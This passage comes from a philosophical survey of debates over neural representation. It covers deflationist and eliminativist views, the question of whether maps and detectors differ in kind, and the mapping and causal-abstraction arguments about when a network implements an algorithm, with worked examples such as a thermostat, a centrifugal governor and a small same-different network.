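Richmond thinks neuroscientists do the same with an animal's environment, using it as a model of the brain. A mouse returning from a search for food often takes an efficient path home. The distances and directions it has travelled determine that path geometrically. If the mouse reliably takes this path, scientists can use the geometrical relation as a first model of what its brain does, and then look for brain processes that correspond to the steps in calculating the path.

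This account also gives error a modest role. When the brain's face area responds to an electrical socket, neuroscientists may call the response a misrepresentation and leave it out of their model of face recognition. If the mistake helps explain how the area works, they may try to model it instead. They can do either without first deciding whether the area "really" represents faces or face-like objects.

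Representational explanations can still fail, because the brain may not work as modeled. Richmond is therefore a realist about the causal processes that such explanations describe, but takes no position on whether there is a property of being a representation. Ecologists can similarly explain a decline in fish by a loss of trees even though biologists have no strict definition of "fish" or "tree".

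Richmond thinks this avoids a dilemma for Egan. Critics such as Ramsey say that if deflationists make representation trivial, they have in effect eliminated it, and if they do not, a realist can adopt their account as a definition. Richmond offers no definition for either criticism to apply to. However, the lack of a definition leaves some of Ramsey's question unanswered. An observer could use a floor plan to model both the map robot and the table robot, since the table robot moves as if it had one. Only the map robot has inner parts that match the steps of the model. Richmond's preference for models that capture those inner steps would favour calling the map robot representational, but then the difference between the mechanisms would largely decide which robot counts as representational, which is what realists wanted a definition to do.

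### A governor without a symbol for speed

*Eliminativists* want to explain at least some kinds of behaviour without representations. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder supported this approach with the example of the centrifugal governor, a device that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

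An engineer could instead build a governor that measures the engine's speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and moves the valve. That device would need symbols for the speed and the target. Van Gelder argued that Watt's governor needs neither, because the arms and the engine continuously affect each other.

It is tempting to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed. When the spindle turns steadily, the angle *θ* between each arm and the vertical satisfies

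cos *θ* = *g* / (*l*Ω²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arm and Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 53 degrees at 70. But if the speed suddenly rises from 60 to 70, the arms take a moment to catch up. On the way they pass 40 degrees, which normally goes with about 62 turns a minute. Van Gelder concluded that the relation between angle and speed is too intricate to call representation, and that equations for how the two change together explain the governor better.

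The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arm angle does represent the speed. The angle carries information about the speed, and the valve uses it to correct the speed, which is why the device works. On this reading, the delay means only that the angle is briefly inaccurate.

The reply succeeds if information with a function is enough for representation. It is less convincing by Ramsey's standards, because the arm passes on influence much as a firing pin does. Richmond allows that someone could describe the governor representationally but sees little benefit in it, because engineers can understand its dynamics directly. Neuroscientists have a similar debate about the motor cortex, a region that controls movement. Some model its cells as tuned to features of the body and environment, while others model its activity as a pattern that unfolds over time and generates commands. Richmond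 thinks the better model should settle that debate, however representation is defined.

### Whether vehicles can be real if content is not

Egan is a realist about vehicles, the physical structures that do the computing. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that this is hard to reconcile with treating content as a gloss, because neuroscientists need content to find the vehicles. The brain produces many signals at once. Researchers look for one that correlates with something they are interested in, such as the appearance of a cue, and provisionally say it represents the cue. Further experiments may lead them to revise both the content and the vehicle. For example, they may decide that the timing of a cell's spikes matters rather than their rate, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells.

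Mace and Roskies grant that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms. But they think it is a "verbal maneuver" to exclude from science a practice that scientists need in order to identify the mechanism. They suspect that Egan will have to either extend her pragmatism about content to vehicles or become a realist about content.

Egan answers a similar objection by saying that scientists can describe what they want to explain in terms of content without their explanation containing any. This answer works well for the filter, whose workings are known, but less well for a large neural network. Researchers can read all of the network's activations, but they usually have to choose a feature and train a probe for it before they can pick out a candidate vehicle. Until they know the mechanism, they have no theory proper to add a gloss to.

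Chirimuuta also questions the division in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. Egan's theory proper contains causal relations and no relations of meaning, but according to Chirimuuta, scientists assume this restriction rather than discovering it. If so, the absence of meaning from the theory proper is weak evidence that brains lack it.

### Face cells that do the same sum

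Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, tries to meet Egan's own conditions for including content in the theory proper. First, scientists must use content to tell one type of state from another. Second, the content must depend on some natural relation between the state and the world, not on what is convenient for the scientist.

Heemskerk's case is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in macaques that respond to faces. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as the texture and colour of the skin. They found that a cell's response is roughly a *dot product*, the sum of the face's numbers after each is multiplied by a weight specific to the cell. If a face had only two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance, a shape cell with weights of 1 and 0 would give 3, and an appearance cell with weights of 0 and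 1 would give 2.

Both types of cell compute a dot product, so Heemskerk argues that this function cannot distinguish them. Their location cannot distinguish them either, because each area studied contains cells of both types. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what each type responds to in the face, which Heemskerk takes to be their content.

Egan could reply that cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk answers that the mathematics doesn't explain why the weights have those values, which make sense only in relation to shape and appearance. But Egan's ecological component already includes correlations between inner states and features of the world, and these correlations would distinguish the two types of cell.

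Heemskerk also has to show that changing the content would change the system. In a thought experiment, all faces become flat but each gives off a distinctive sound, which the former shape cells now pick up. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or it recognises them in a new way, because the cells' weights now relate to sound. Heemskerk counts this change in weights as a change in function, but earlier treated shape and appearance cells as computing the same function despite their different weights. Egan's filter is a cleaner test because its calculation stays the same when the engineer connects the microphone.

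The study does show that neuroscientists need more than a description of the mathematics. Heemskerk usefully adds that content should include only what the rest of the brain can extract from a cell. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces from the activity of about 200 cells, but this doesn't establish that the monkey's brain does the same.

### Whether anyone has observed a representation

Thomson and Piccinini (2018) argue in *Neural Representations Observed* that the debate should already be over, because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory. Drayson (2025) sets out their evidence in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* and disputes their conclusion.

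Thomson and Piccinini require a sensory representation to carry information about something outside the system, to belong to a range of signals that map systematically onto a range of external states, and to guide behaviour. They cite cells in the retina that respond to movement in one direction, and cells in the prefrontal cortex that stay active while an animal has to remember a stimulus that has gone. They also cite interventions. For example, electrically stimulating motion-sensitive cells in monkeys affects where the animals look.

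Drayson replies that brain scans do not show neural activity directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer activity using statistics and assumptions about the task. An electrode in a single cell comes closer to direct observation, but it records a change in voltage. To call that change a representation, a neuroscientist must decide that it meets criteria that come from a theory, such as Thomson and Piccinini's.

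The argument from manipulation draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that experimenters can know that electrons exist because they can spray them onto a metal ball to change its charge. Drayson accepts that stimulating cells or removing brain tissue manipulates something real. But someone who rejects representations can accept every such result and say that the experimenters manipulated cells that influence behaviour. Drayson does not conclude that representations do not exist. The case for them still depends on whether the best theory of the brain needs them.

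Neural networks illustrate Drayson's point especially well. They are easier to observe and manipulate than any brain, because engineers can read any activation exactly and set it to any value. Yet engineers still disagree about which activations represent something.

Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that single cells, maps on the surface of the brain and patterns across many cells all fail to meet the conditions for map-like, or structural, representations. Facchin adopts Gładziejewski's four conditions and requires each part of the vehicle to match exactly one part of the target, which rules out a map on which one dot stands for both Paris and Rome. If Facchin is right, philosophers who want both real structural representations and explanations in terms of mechanisms would have to give up one of them.

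How damaging this is depends on how exact a match the conditions should require, since ordinary maps are useful even with some errors. Thomson and Piccinini's survey also leaves out the brain's representation of space, where place cells provide some of the best evidence for an inner map.

### What researchers mean by the word

If neuroscientists agreed on when to call something a representation, philosophers could at least start from their usage. Favela and Machery (2023) used a survey to test for such agreement in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, Favela and Machery analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

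The participants read about experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, usually of faces. They then rated six descriptions from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The descriptions were that the brain activity represented the picture, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. Each participant completed four studies in random order.

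| Study | What differed between groups | Main result for "representing" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the response came from a single neuron or a brain area | No sign that the difference mattered |
| 2 | Whether the area responded only to faces or also to houses | Psychologists agreed more if it responded only to faces; no significant effect for neuroscientists |
| 3 | Whether the area was shown as part of a larger network for recognising faces | No significant effect |
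| 4 | Nothing; an area for faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say it misrepresented the house |

A large majority of participants said that cognition involves representations. But in the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity represented the picture. They were more willing to say that the brain responded to the picture, processed it or carried information about it. Most answers clustered around the middle, so the average did not hide two opposing camps. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is probably unclear and that scientists should either make it more precise or stop using it.

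Participants may also have given neutral answers because they thought that the activity was not a representation, as Favela and Machery acknowledge for part of their results. Many philosophers would also hesitate to call the activity a representation if they knew only that an area responds to faces. The third study is harder to explain this way, because it added evidence that other parts of the brain use the response. The fourth suggests that many scientists use "representation" without implying the possibility of error, which philosophers consider essential. Richmond has the more general reservation that such surveys examine what scientists think representation is rather than how the notion contributes to their work.

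Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa accept that the concept of representation is ambiguous but deny that this is a defect, because nobody yet knows whether single cells, networks or processes that unfold over time will explain abilities such as perception and memory. They think clarifying the concept will take more experiments as well as philosophical debate. They reject using the word merely to make research sound more impressive.

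Their example is the retina. Pressing on a closed eye makes people see spots of light, because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light. Scientists still say that these cells represent light, since they want to explain vision. A reader of their article asks how scientists will recognise a successful explanation if they cannot yet say what it would be. For the retina, agreeing on which ability to explain is enough to choose between light and pressure. Researchers studying the states inside a language model often do not agree on which ability to explain, which might be predicting text, describing the world or pleasing a judge.

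## Do maps and detectors differ in kind?

Ramsey's view that only stand-ins represent depends on a difference in kind between maps and detectors. Several critics argue that there is none, because some detectors have every feature that supposedly makes maps special. If the critics are right, anyone who holds Ramsey's view must either accept that detectors represent or deny that inner maps do.

### Detectors that mirror what they detect

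A thermostat shows how a detector can share the structure of what it detects. It contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the room warms. Suppose the tip of the strip moves 1 millimetre for every 2 °C and touches one of four electrical contacts, each of which sets the heater to a different power.

| Room temperature | Position of the tip | Heater power | Position of the tip with an odd alloy |
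|---|---|---|---|
| 16 °C | 1 mm | 3 kW | 3 mm |
| 18 °C | 2 mm | 2 kW | 1 mm |
| 20 °C | 3 mm | 1 kW | 4 mm |
| 22 °C | 4 mm | Off | 2 mm |

In each of the six possible pairs of temperatures, the normal strip's tip is further along at the warmer temperature. If *R* is "further along than" and *S* is "warmer than", this strip meets the definition of structural similarity, just as a road map does.

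Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that every detector mirrors what it detects. The argument compares Gallistel's account of structural representations with Dretske's account of detectors:

1. For Gallistel, a structural representation mirrors something in the world, causal links maintain the match, and the representation guides behaviour towards that thing.
2. For Dretske, a detector reliably responds to something in the world, and the system uses it to guide behaviour towards that thing because it responds in this way.
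3. Anything that reliably varies with something else mirrors it at some level of detail.
4. Therefore, whatever fits one account also fits the other.

The third step may seem doubtful for detectors that are only on or off. Morgan compares the oil light on a car's dashboard with the fuel gauge. The light has two states and the gauge has many, so the light makes fewer distinctions, but both are measuring instruments.

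Morgan's main biological example is the circadian clock, a chemical cycle of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the sun. Gallistel and Dretske both count such clocks as representations. Neither account counts the 47-hour cycle of a Somalian cavefish that evolved in darkness, because the cycle does not track anything outside the fish that it helps the fish deal with.

Ramsey could reply that Gallistel's account leaves out reasoning with a surrogate. But Morgan points out that Ramsey himself accepts the toy car steered by a slot as a case of such reasoning. Ramsey seems to require something like inference or learning from detectors, while accepting maps that do no more than guide a pin along a slot.

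Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, also conclude that maps and detectors differ only in degree. Defenders of structural representations had claimed that these have two advantages over detectors: they explain how content can have effects, and their content is more determinate. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that maps and detectors do equally well in both respects.

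### Whether the thermostat uses the order

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that a detector can mirror what it detects, but deny that the mirroring contributes to how well the detector works. The odd alloy in the table illustrates their argument. With it, the warmer of two temperatures puts the tip further along in only three of the six pairs, which is no better than chance. If an engineer moves the contacts so that each temperature still produces the right heater power, the room stays just as comfortable. The thermostat works only if each position goes with the right temperature, but the order of the positions makes no difference.

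Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, replies that every detector relies on at least the order of its states in time. If the room warms from 16 to 22 °C in four steps, but the normal thermostat's tip moves out of order, to 1, 3, 2 and then 4 millimetres, the heater supplies 1 kilowatt instead of 2 at 18 °C, and the room is too cold. Facchin concludes that the thermostat exploits a match between the sequence of temperatures and the sequence of tip positions. He thinks any detector must exploit such a match, because a state that did not change along with its target would not detect it.

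A defender of maps can dispute this step. The heater supplies the wrong power because the tip is in the wrong place at 18 °C, and it would do so whatever happened before or afterwards. The sequence is wrong only because individual positions are wrong.

Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes a test that separates the two. Experimenters change the relation among a detector's states while keeping each state matched to the same condition, then see whether the system does worse. For example, some crickets have cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose such a cell fires 50 times as fast when there is ultrasound, and a drug raises this to 100 times. The cricket should escape as often as before, because its escape depends only on whether the cell is "on" or "off". Nobody can run this test on the order of states in time, because changing the order also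 stops individual states from matching their conditions. Facchin's example therefore gives no reason to think that the thermostat uses the sequence as well as the individual positions.

A small addition to the thermostat would make the order of the tip's positions matter. Suppose the engineer installs a circuit that subtracts the tip's position an hour ago from its present position, and turns the heater down early if the room is warming quickly. When the room goes from 18 to 20 °C, the normal tip moves forward 1 millimetre, and the circuit correctly registers a rise of 2 degrees. With the odd alloy, the tip moves from 1 to 4 millimetres, and the circuit registers a rise of 6 degrees. When the room warms further to 22 °C, the tip moves back 2 millimetres, and the circuit registers a fall of 4 degrees. Moving the four contacts no longer solves the problem, because the heater's power now depends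 on the difference between two positions.

The strip is the same with or without the circuit, so whether a system uses a structure depends on what the rest of the system does with it.

### Absent targets and detectable errors

The ordinary strip fails Gładziejewski's other two conditions. It is not decouplable, because it cannot move to its 22 °C position while it is at 16 °C, and nothing in the thermostat checks whether the tip is in the right place. Facchin argues that more elaborate detectors meet these conditions.

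Facchin describes a robot that had to follow a moving target by sight. When the target was out of view, a touch detector fed its own noisy output back into itself until the robot began to turn and look around. The detector thus guided behaviour towards a target the robot had no contact with. But the robot would have turned in the same way wherever the target was, so the detector's activity was no substitute for information about the target. The map robot's grid, by contrast, leads to different routes depending on where the office is.

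A better example is Morgan's, the plant *Lavatera cretica*, which turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise. Its clock keeps this up for several days without sunlight. The clock thus works when its target is absent, but works well only while it stays in step with the sun. Morgan concludes that such clocks are representations, but that their use offline, without current input from the target, does not make them *mental* representations. Explaining memory or planning would require a richer notion than that of a structure that can be used offline.

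Facchin's example of error detection is a robot with a separate network for each sense. Each network compares the input it receives with the input it should receive given what the rest of the robot is doing. For example, the image should expand when the robot moves forward. Any mismatch helps to drive the motors. Facchin argues that when this robot searched a T-shaped maze for a reward, its detectors met all four conditions, because it had no contact with the reward at the start. However, the conditions are supposed to hold between one vehicle and one target. Here the absent target is the reward, while the errors the robot detects concern what it sees and feels.

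Facchin's final example is an imaginary smoke alarm in a building where fires also produce heavy fumes. The fumes stay near the floor, out of reach of the sensor on the ceiling, and remain after the fire is out. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm rings and releases it slowly afterwards. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge in the capacitor, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the fumes remain. A timer and a heat sensor switch the alarm off if the smoke signal was false. Facchin argues that the capacitor meets all four conditions but is only a battery, so meeting them cannot be enough for representation.

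The error check does not help the defender much, since it leaves the capacitor's behaviour unchanged. But it is less obvious that the capacitor is only a battery. A battery that kept the alarm going for a random length of time would be useless here. To understand why the alarm stops at the right moment, an engineer has to know that more charge goes with more fumes. This is the kind of explanation Ramsey thinks maps provide, so someone who finds it convincing for maps could accept the capacitor as a very simple stand-in.

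Facchin has a stronger argument against the claim that a state represents if its accuracy causes success. The more often a gun's firing pin fails to match the position of the trigger, the less reliable the gun becomes. If the pin's function of indicating the trigger's position gives it accuracy conditions, then its accuracy causes success too. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal test can therefore show that a match contributes to success without showing that anything is a representation.

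Morgan and Facchin largely agree about what detectors can do but draw opposite conclusions. Morgan accepts detectors as representations, while Facchin assumes, with Ramsey, that they are not and concludes that structural representations don't qualify either. Their shared premise, that detectors and structural representations have the same functional profile, doesn't favour either conclusion.

### Five definitions

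Artiga thinks critics and defenders are partly arguing about different things, because "using a structure" can mean several things. Artiga distinguishes five definitions, each stricter than the one before.

| Definition | What it requires | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A match in structure explains how the system succeeds by using individual states | The cricket's ultrasound cell |
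| 2 | The system also uses the relations among the states | A bee's learned link between a colour and nectar |
| 3 | Some component responds to those relations | Cells that may signal that two features belong to one object by firing in step |
| 4 | The system performs different mathematical operations on the states | An insect's comparison of a remembered view with the present one |
| 5 | The system can also use the states offline | Place cells in a rat |

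The bee shows how little the second definition requires. Suppose a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, and the bees there learn to link pink with nectar. When the paint comes off, they can no longer use that link to find food, while bees that learned to link yellow with nectar near a field of sunflowers can still use theirs. The link in a bee's brain helps it find food only if it matches a lasting link in the world. But the mechanism that forms this link may be no more than two connected detectors.

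Something that looks like a map may also fail the second definition. In V1, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One hypothesis is that this layout only shortens the wiring between cells that need to communicate. If so, moving the cells without changing their connections would not affect vision, and the brain does not use the layout to represent space. Place cells, by contrast, form a map without a map-like layout, since neighbouring cells in the hippocampus are generally no more likely to stand for nearby places than any other two.

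Artiga argues that the definitions face a dilemma. The first two admit simple detectors or pairs of them, so they cannot provide the distinction the strict view needs. The other three exclude such cases, but then their added requirements, rather than the map, may be what makes a mechanism representational. Thinking about absent things, for example, is a good sign of representation with or without a map. Artiga adds that the requirements may not form a natural group, since a mechanism can meet one without the others. Biological clocks, for instance, work offline without performing rich calculations.

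The first half of this reply to the strict view is hasty. Detectors and maps both have structure, so structure alone cannot explain why only maps represent, but it can still matter in combination with another feature. The map robot can plan a trip without driving because it can use its map offline, and the plan works because the map matches the corridors. Artiga's point that a mechanism can meet one requirement without meeting the others is harder to answer. It suggests that researchers should report which requirements a mechanism meets instead of giving a single verdict.

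### Replies on behalf of maps

Lee and Calder begin their defense of structural representations by separating five kinds of objection. Three are conceptual. "A priori" objections are that only whole people or animals can represent, so it is nonsense to say that part of a brain does. "Function" objections are about whether the four conditions describe a representational role, and "content" objections are about what could give such states a meaning. The other two kinds, "best theory" and "interpretation" objections, are empirical and concern whether the best theories in cognitive science need structural representations.

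Lee and Calder answer the a priori objection by pointing out that a whole and its parts can share a property. Planets and their atoms both rotate, and "rotate" means the same thing in both cases. Scientists may similarly discover that parts of a brain do something relevantly like what people do with maps.

Facchin's argument is a function objection, and Lee and Calder consider several answers. Defenders could look for a fifth condition, although nobody has proposed a good one. They could make the existing conditions more precise, since the match between a thermostat and a room is much weaker than the match a rat would need to plan a route. They could treat the difference between maps and detectors as one of degree, or they could accept Facchin's elaborate detectors as representations, because an ordinary detector, such as a single cell that fires at a stimulus, would still not qualify.

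Accepting the elaborate detectors as representations answers Facchin and concedes little, but it gives up Ramsey's claim that detectors as a class are only causal mediators. A more precise criterion would keep more of the strict view. As the thermostat with the subtracting circuit suggests, a structure could count as a representation only if some component responds to relations among the structure's parts.

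Maley would draw the line elsewhere. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* argues that structural representations are just analogue representations, such as liquid thermometers and clocks with hands. Maley's summary, *Structural and Analog Representation*, explains that these use magnitudes that are already ordered, such as heights or angles. The order in the vehicle can therefore mirror the order in the target without anyone stipulating it. A thermometer varies along one dimension, while the points of a photograph also vary across the two dimensions of its surface.

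This separates the normal strip from the odd alloy, whose positions are in effect arbitrary labels for temperatures. It also puts thermometers and photographs in the same category, which agrees with critics who think they differ only in richness. But it fits the map robot less well. Computers usually store numbers in binary, where 20 is 10100 and 15 is 01111. The pattern for 20 contains fewer ones, so it is not obviously a larger physical magnitude. The routine that adds up distances still treats 20 as more than 15. Here the order depends on how the system processes the patterns, which again suggests that use matters more than the form of the vehicle.

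### Commands and triggers

Detectors are states on the input side of a system. Ward calls their counterpart on the output side a *trigger*, a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. A nerve cell running from the spinal cord to a muscle is a trigger, because it can make the muscle contract in only one way. Ward contrasts it with a state in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. This state can produce a grasp with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object, so it can represent the grasp as something to be done.

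This is decoupling from any particular behaviour, whereas Facchin discusses decoupling from the target. Ward thinks both help to explain how a system achieves the same thing as conditions vary. The state only needs to be able to work in several ways, so a premotor state that had always produced the same finger movements would still qualify if it could adjust to an injured finger.

Ward also requires that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that maintain balance help a person throw a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they contribute in the same general way to many other actions.

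The difficulty is deciding how finely to divide behaviours. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute. If these are different behaviours, the heart has several ways of circulating blood and would count as representing that outcome. Ward suggests that the purposes of an explanation might determine which differences matter, but then a state represents only relative to those purposes. Alternatively, two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently. That would make the distinction less dependent on the observer, but Ward acknowledges that it may be circular or raise a similar problem about that system. Ward takes no position on whether detectors represent, so one can accept this account of commands and still disagree about maps.

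### Differences in kind and in degree

Maps and detectors differ in degree in how they mirror the world. An oil light, a thermometer and a city map differ in how many states they have and how many relations among those states match the world. Decoupling also comes in degrees in many real systems. Rutar and colleagues, whom Lee and Calder cite, argue that brain activity can depend more or less on outside stimulation, with no sharp boundary between detecting and imagining. The flexibility of Ward's commands likewise depends on how finely one counts behaviours.

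Having a component that responds to a relation among states is closer to a difference in kind. The thermostat with the subtracting circuit has such a component, while the ordinary one does not. This criterion also doesn't rely on intuitions about whether a device looks like a map. But it is easy to meet, and a defender who finds the improved thermostat too simple to represent anything will have to require more relations or more varied operations, which are again matters of degree. Error detection can also be a yes-or-no matter, but it belongs to the whole system and, as the smoke alarm shows, adding it may not change how the supposed representation works.

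The criterion also changes what counts as evidence for a map inside a neural network. Paul and Patricia Churchland have argued that trained networks mirror the world because the distances between their patterns of activity match similarities between real categories. Artiga replies that researchers still have to show the network uses those distances. They could test this by changing the distances while keeping each pattern matched to its category, then checking whether the network gets worse at its task.

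## Which mappings between inner states and the world count

To show that a network mirrors some part of the world, researchers need a mapping from its internal states to conditions in the world. If any mapping is allowed, they will nearly always find one that works, even for systems that plainly represent nothing. A match is therefore evidence only if there are limits on which mappings are allowed.

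### Coffee, rocks and walls

Suppose the map robot drives from the mailroom through the kitchen to the library and comes back the same way. Meanwhile, a cup of coffee cools on a desk.

| Minute | Robot's position | Temperature of the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mailroom | 80 °C |
| 1 | Kitchen | 78 °C |
| 2 | Library | 76 °C |
| 3 | Kitchen | 74 °C |
| 4 | Mailroom | 72 °C |

An observer can decide that 80 °C or 72 °C stands for the mailroom, 78 °C or 74 °C for the kitchen, and 76 °C for the library. Under this mapping, the coffee's temperature always corresponds to the robot's location. The observer can construct such a mapping for any route, because the coffee is never at the same temperature twice and each temperature can stand for whichever room the robot is in at that moment.

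The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of mapping in 1988 to attack the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. His argument applies to what *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account, on which a physical system runs a program if some mapping pairs their states so that whenever the program would change state, the system makes the matching change. Shagrir reports that Putnam proved that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A rock would then run every such program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the result to the freedom to define states arbitrarily, including by joining unrelated ones with "or", as in "78 °C or 74 °C".

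Searle makes a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. The wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the same structure as WordStar, a word processor of the time. On the usual definition, the wall is therefore running WordStar.

The coffee mapping fails because it holds only for the route the robot actually took. If the robot had turned back at the kitchen, the coffee would have cooled as before, and the mapping would still have placed the robot in the library. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) rejects Putnam's argument and proposes a stricter account of running a program, which requires that the system would also have behaved correctly in cases that did not occur.

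This condition is still too weak. The rock would meet it if someone attached a dial with one position for each way the program could have run, and defined the rock's states by the time and the dial's position. Chalmers therefore considers programs whose states have several components. Each component needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. A temperature has no such parts, so it fails this requirement. The map robot meets it because each square of the grid has its own place in memory and the search routine responds to each one.

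In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) disputes the appeal to what would have happened in accounts of consciousness. It can seem odd that a person's present experience should depend on events that never occur. The appeal is less odd for representation, since a robot's map is useful largely because it would have led the robot along a different route if the destination had been different.

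### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make the causal reply precise. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if an observer can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two always have matching results. The observer can change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the change first and run the algorithm. Both must give the same answer. In symbols,

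*τ*(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after *ω*(*i*)),

where *L* is the network, *H* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. The function *τ* translates states, and *ω* translates interventions.

In their example from psychology, a child or an animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, while pigeons have not shown that they can. One algorithm for the task records in variable *B*₁ whether the first pair match and in *B*₂ whether the second pair match, then answers "yes" if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

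The network has four inputs, two layers of four units, and an output. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with 0. With the inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄, the first layer computes

*x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃.

The outputs of the first two units add up to *a*, the size of the difference within the first pair, and those of the other two add up to *b*, the size of the difference within the second pair. The second layer computes *a* − *b*, *b* − *a*, *a* and *b*. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others. An output of 0 means "yes", and anything higher means "no".

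| Pairs | Inputs | First layer | Second layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 1, 1 and 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Only the second match | 1, 0 and 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | No |
| Only the first match | 1, 1 and 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | No |
| Neither match | 1, 0 and 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98, replaced by 0 | Yes |

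Geiger and colleagues print the last two weights as 0.99, but the example works only with −0.99. With positive weights, the output for two unmatched pairs would be 1.98, which gives the wrong answer, "no".

The translation assigns *B*₁ to the first two units of the first layer and *B*₂ to the other two. Equal values in a variable's two units mean that the corresponding pair matches. To test this, an experimenter can run the network on 1, 1 and 1, 0, for which it answers "no". The experimenter then replaces the first two units' values with 1 and 0, the values they have when the first pair is 1, 0. Now *a* and *b* are both 1, the output is 0, and the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm gives the same result when *B*₁ changes to "different" while *B*₂ is already "different".

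Geiger and colleagues report that researchers could not find separate groups of units for *B*₁ and *B*₂ in a network that had learned the task from examples, but did find the two variables after rotating the space of activations. This is like describing a position in a room by its distance along the diagonals instead of along the walls. The rotation is an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into coordinates that an experimenter can assign to the algorithm's variables. It has to be reversible so that the experimenter can change a coordinate and translate the result back into activations.

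### A circuit that skips a step

Once alignment maps are part of the definition, what counts as a representation depends heavily on which maps the definition includes. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. One of its inner variables, *D*₁, records whether the first pair of inputs match. The other, *D*₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies *D*₂. This circuit never compares the second pair separately or uses *D*₁.

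A reversible translation still turns it into the first algorithm by setting *B*₁ equal to *D*₁ and setting *B*₂ to "match" exactly when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. For example, if the first pair differ and the answer is "yes", the second pair must differ too. An observer can always work out the missing comparison this way, although the circuit never makes it.

The interventions show how contrived the translation is. If an experimenter changes *D*₁ alone, the output stays the same. To set *B*₁ to "different", the experimenter must fix *D*₁ at "different" and replace the rule for *D*₂ with one that reports whether the second pair differ. This adds a comparison that the circuit lacked. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that exact agreement under interventions does not establish where in a system each of the algorithm's variables is represented.

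Geiger and colleagues are nevertheless inclined to count the second circuit as an implementation of the algorithm, because the translation gives an experimenter perfect control over the circuit in terms that people understand. They think a purely causal account cannot require more than that. They add that a true claim that a circuit implements an algorithm may explain very little. In the terms of the three-robot example, the algorithm is a recoverable model of the second circuit, but the circuit does not use it.

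### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the alignment map, the problem is completely general. Any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
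- In every layer, some pattern of activations would lead to each possible answer.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which set a variable to a value it takes on some other input.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. Since no layer loses information, the activations in a layer determine the input. An alignment map can therefore identify the input, calculate what the algorithm's variable should be, and put the result in a coordinate of its own. When an experimenter changes that coordinate, the map run in reverse selects activations that make the later layers produce the required answer, so the alignment map has in effect carried out the algorithm itself.

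This is a stronger result than Putnam's, because the mapping gets the interventions right as well as the actual sequence of states. But it proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity on several networks to test whether researchers could find such maps in practice.

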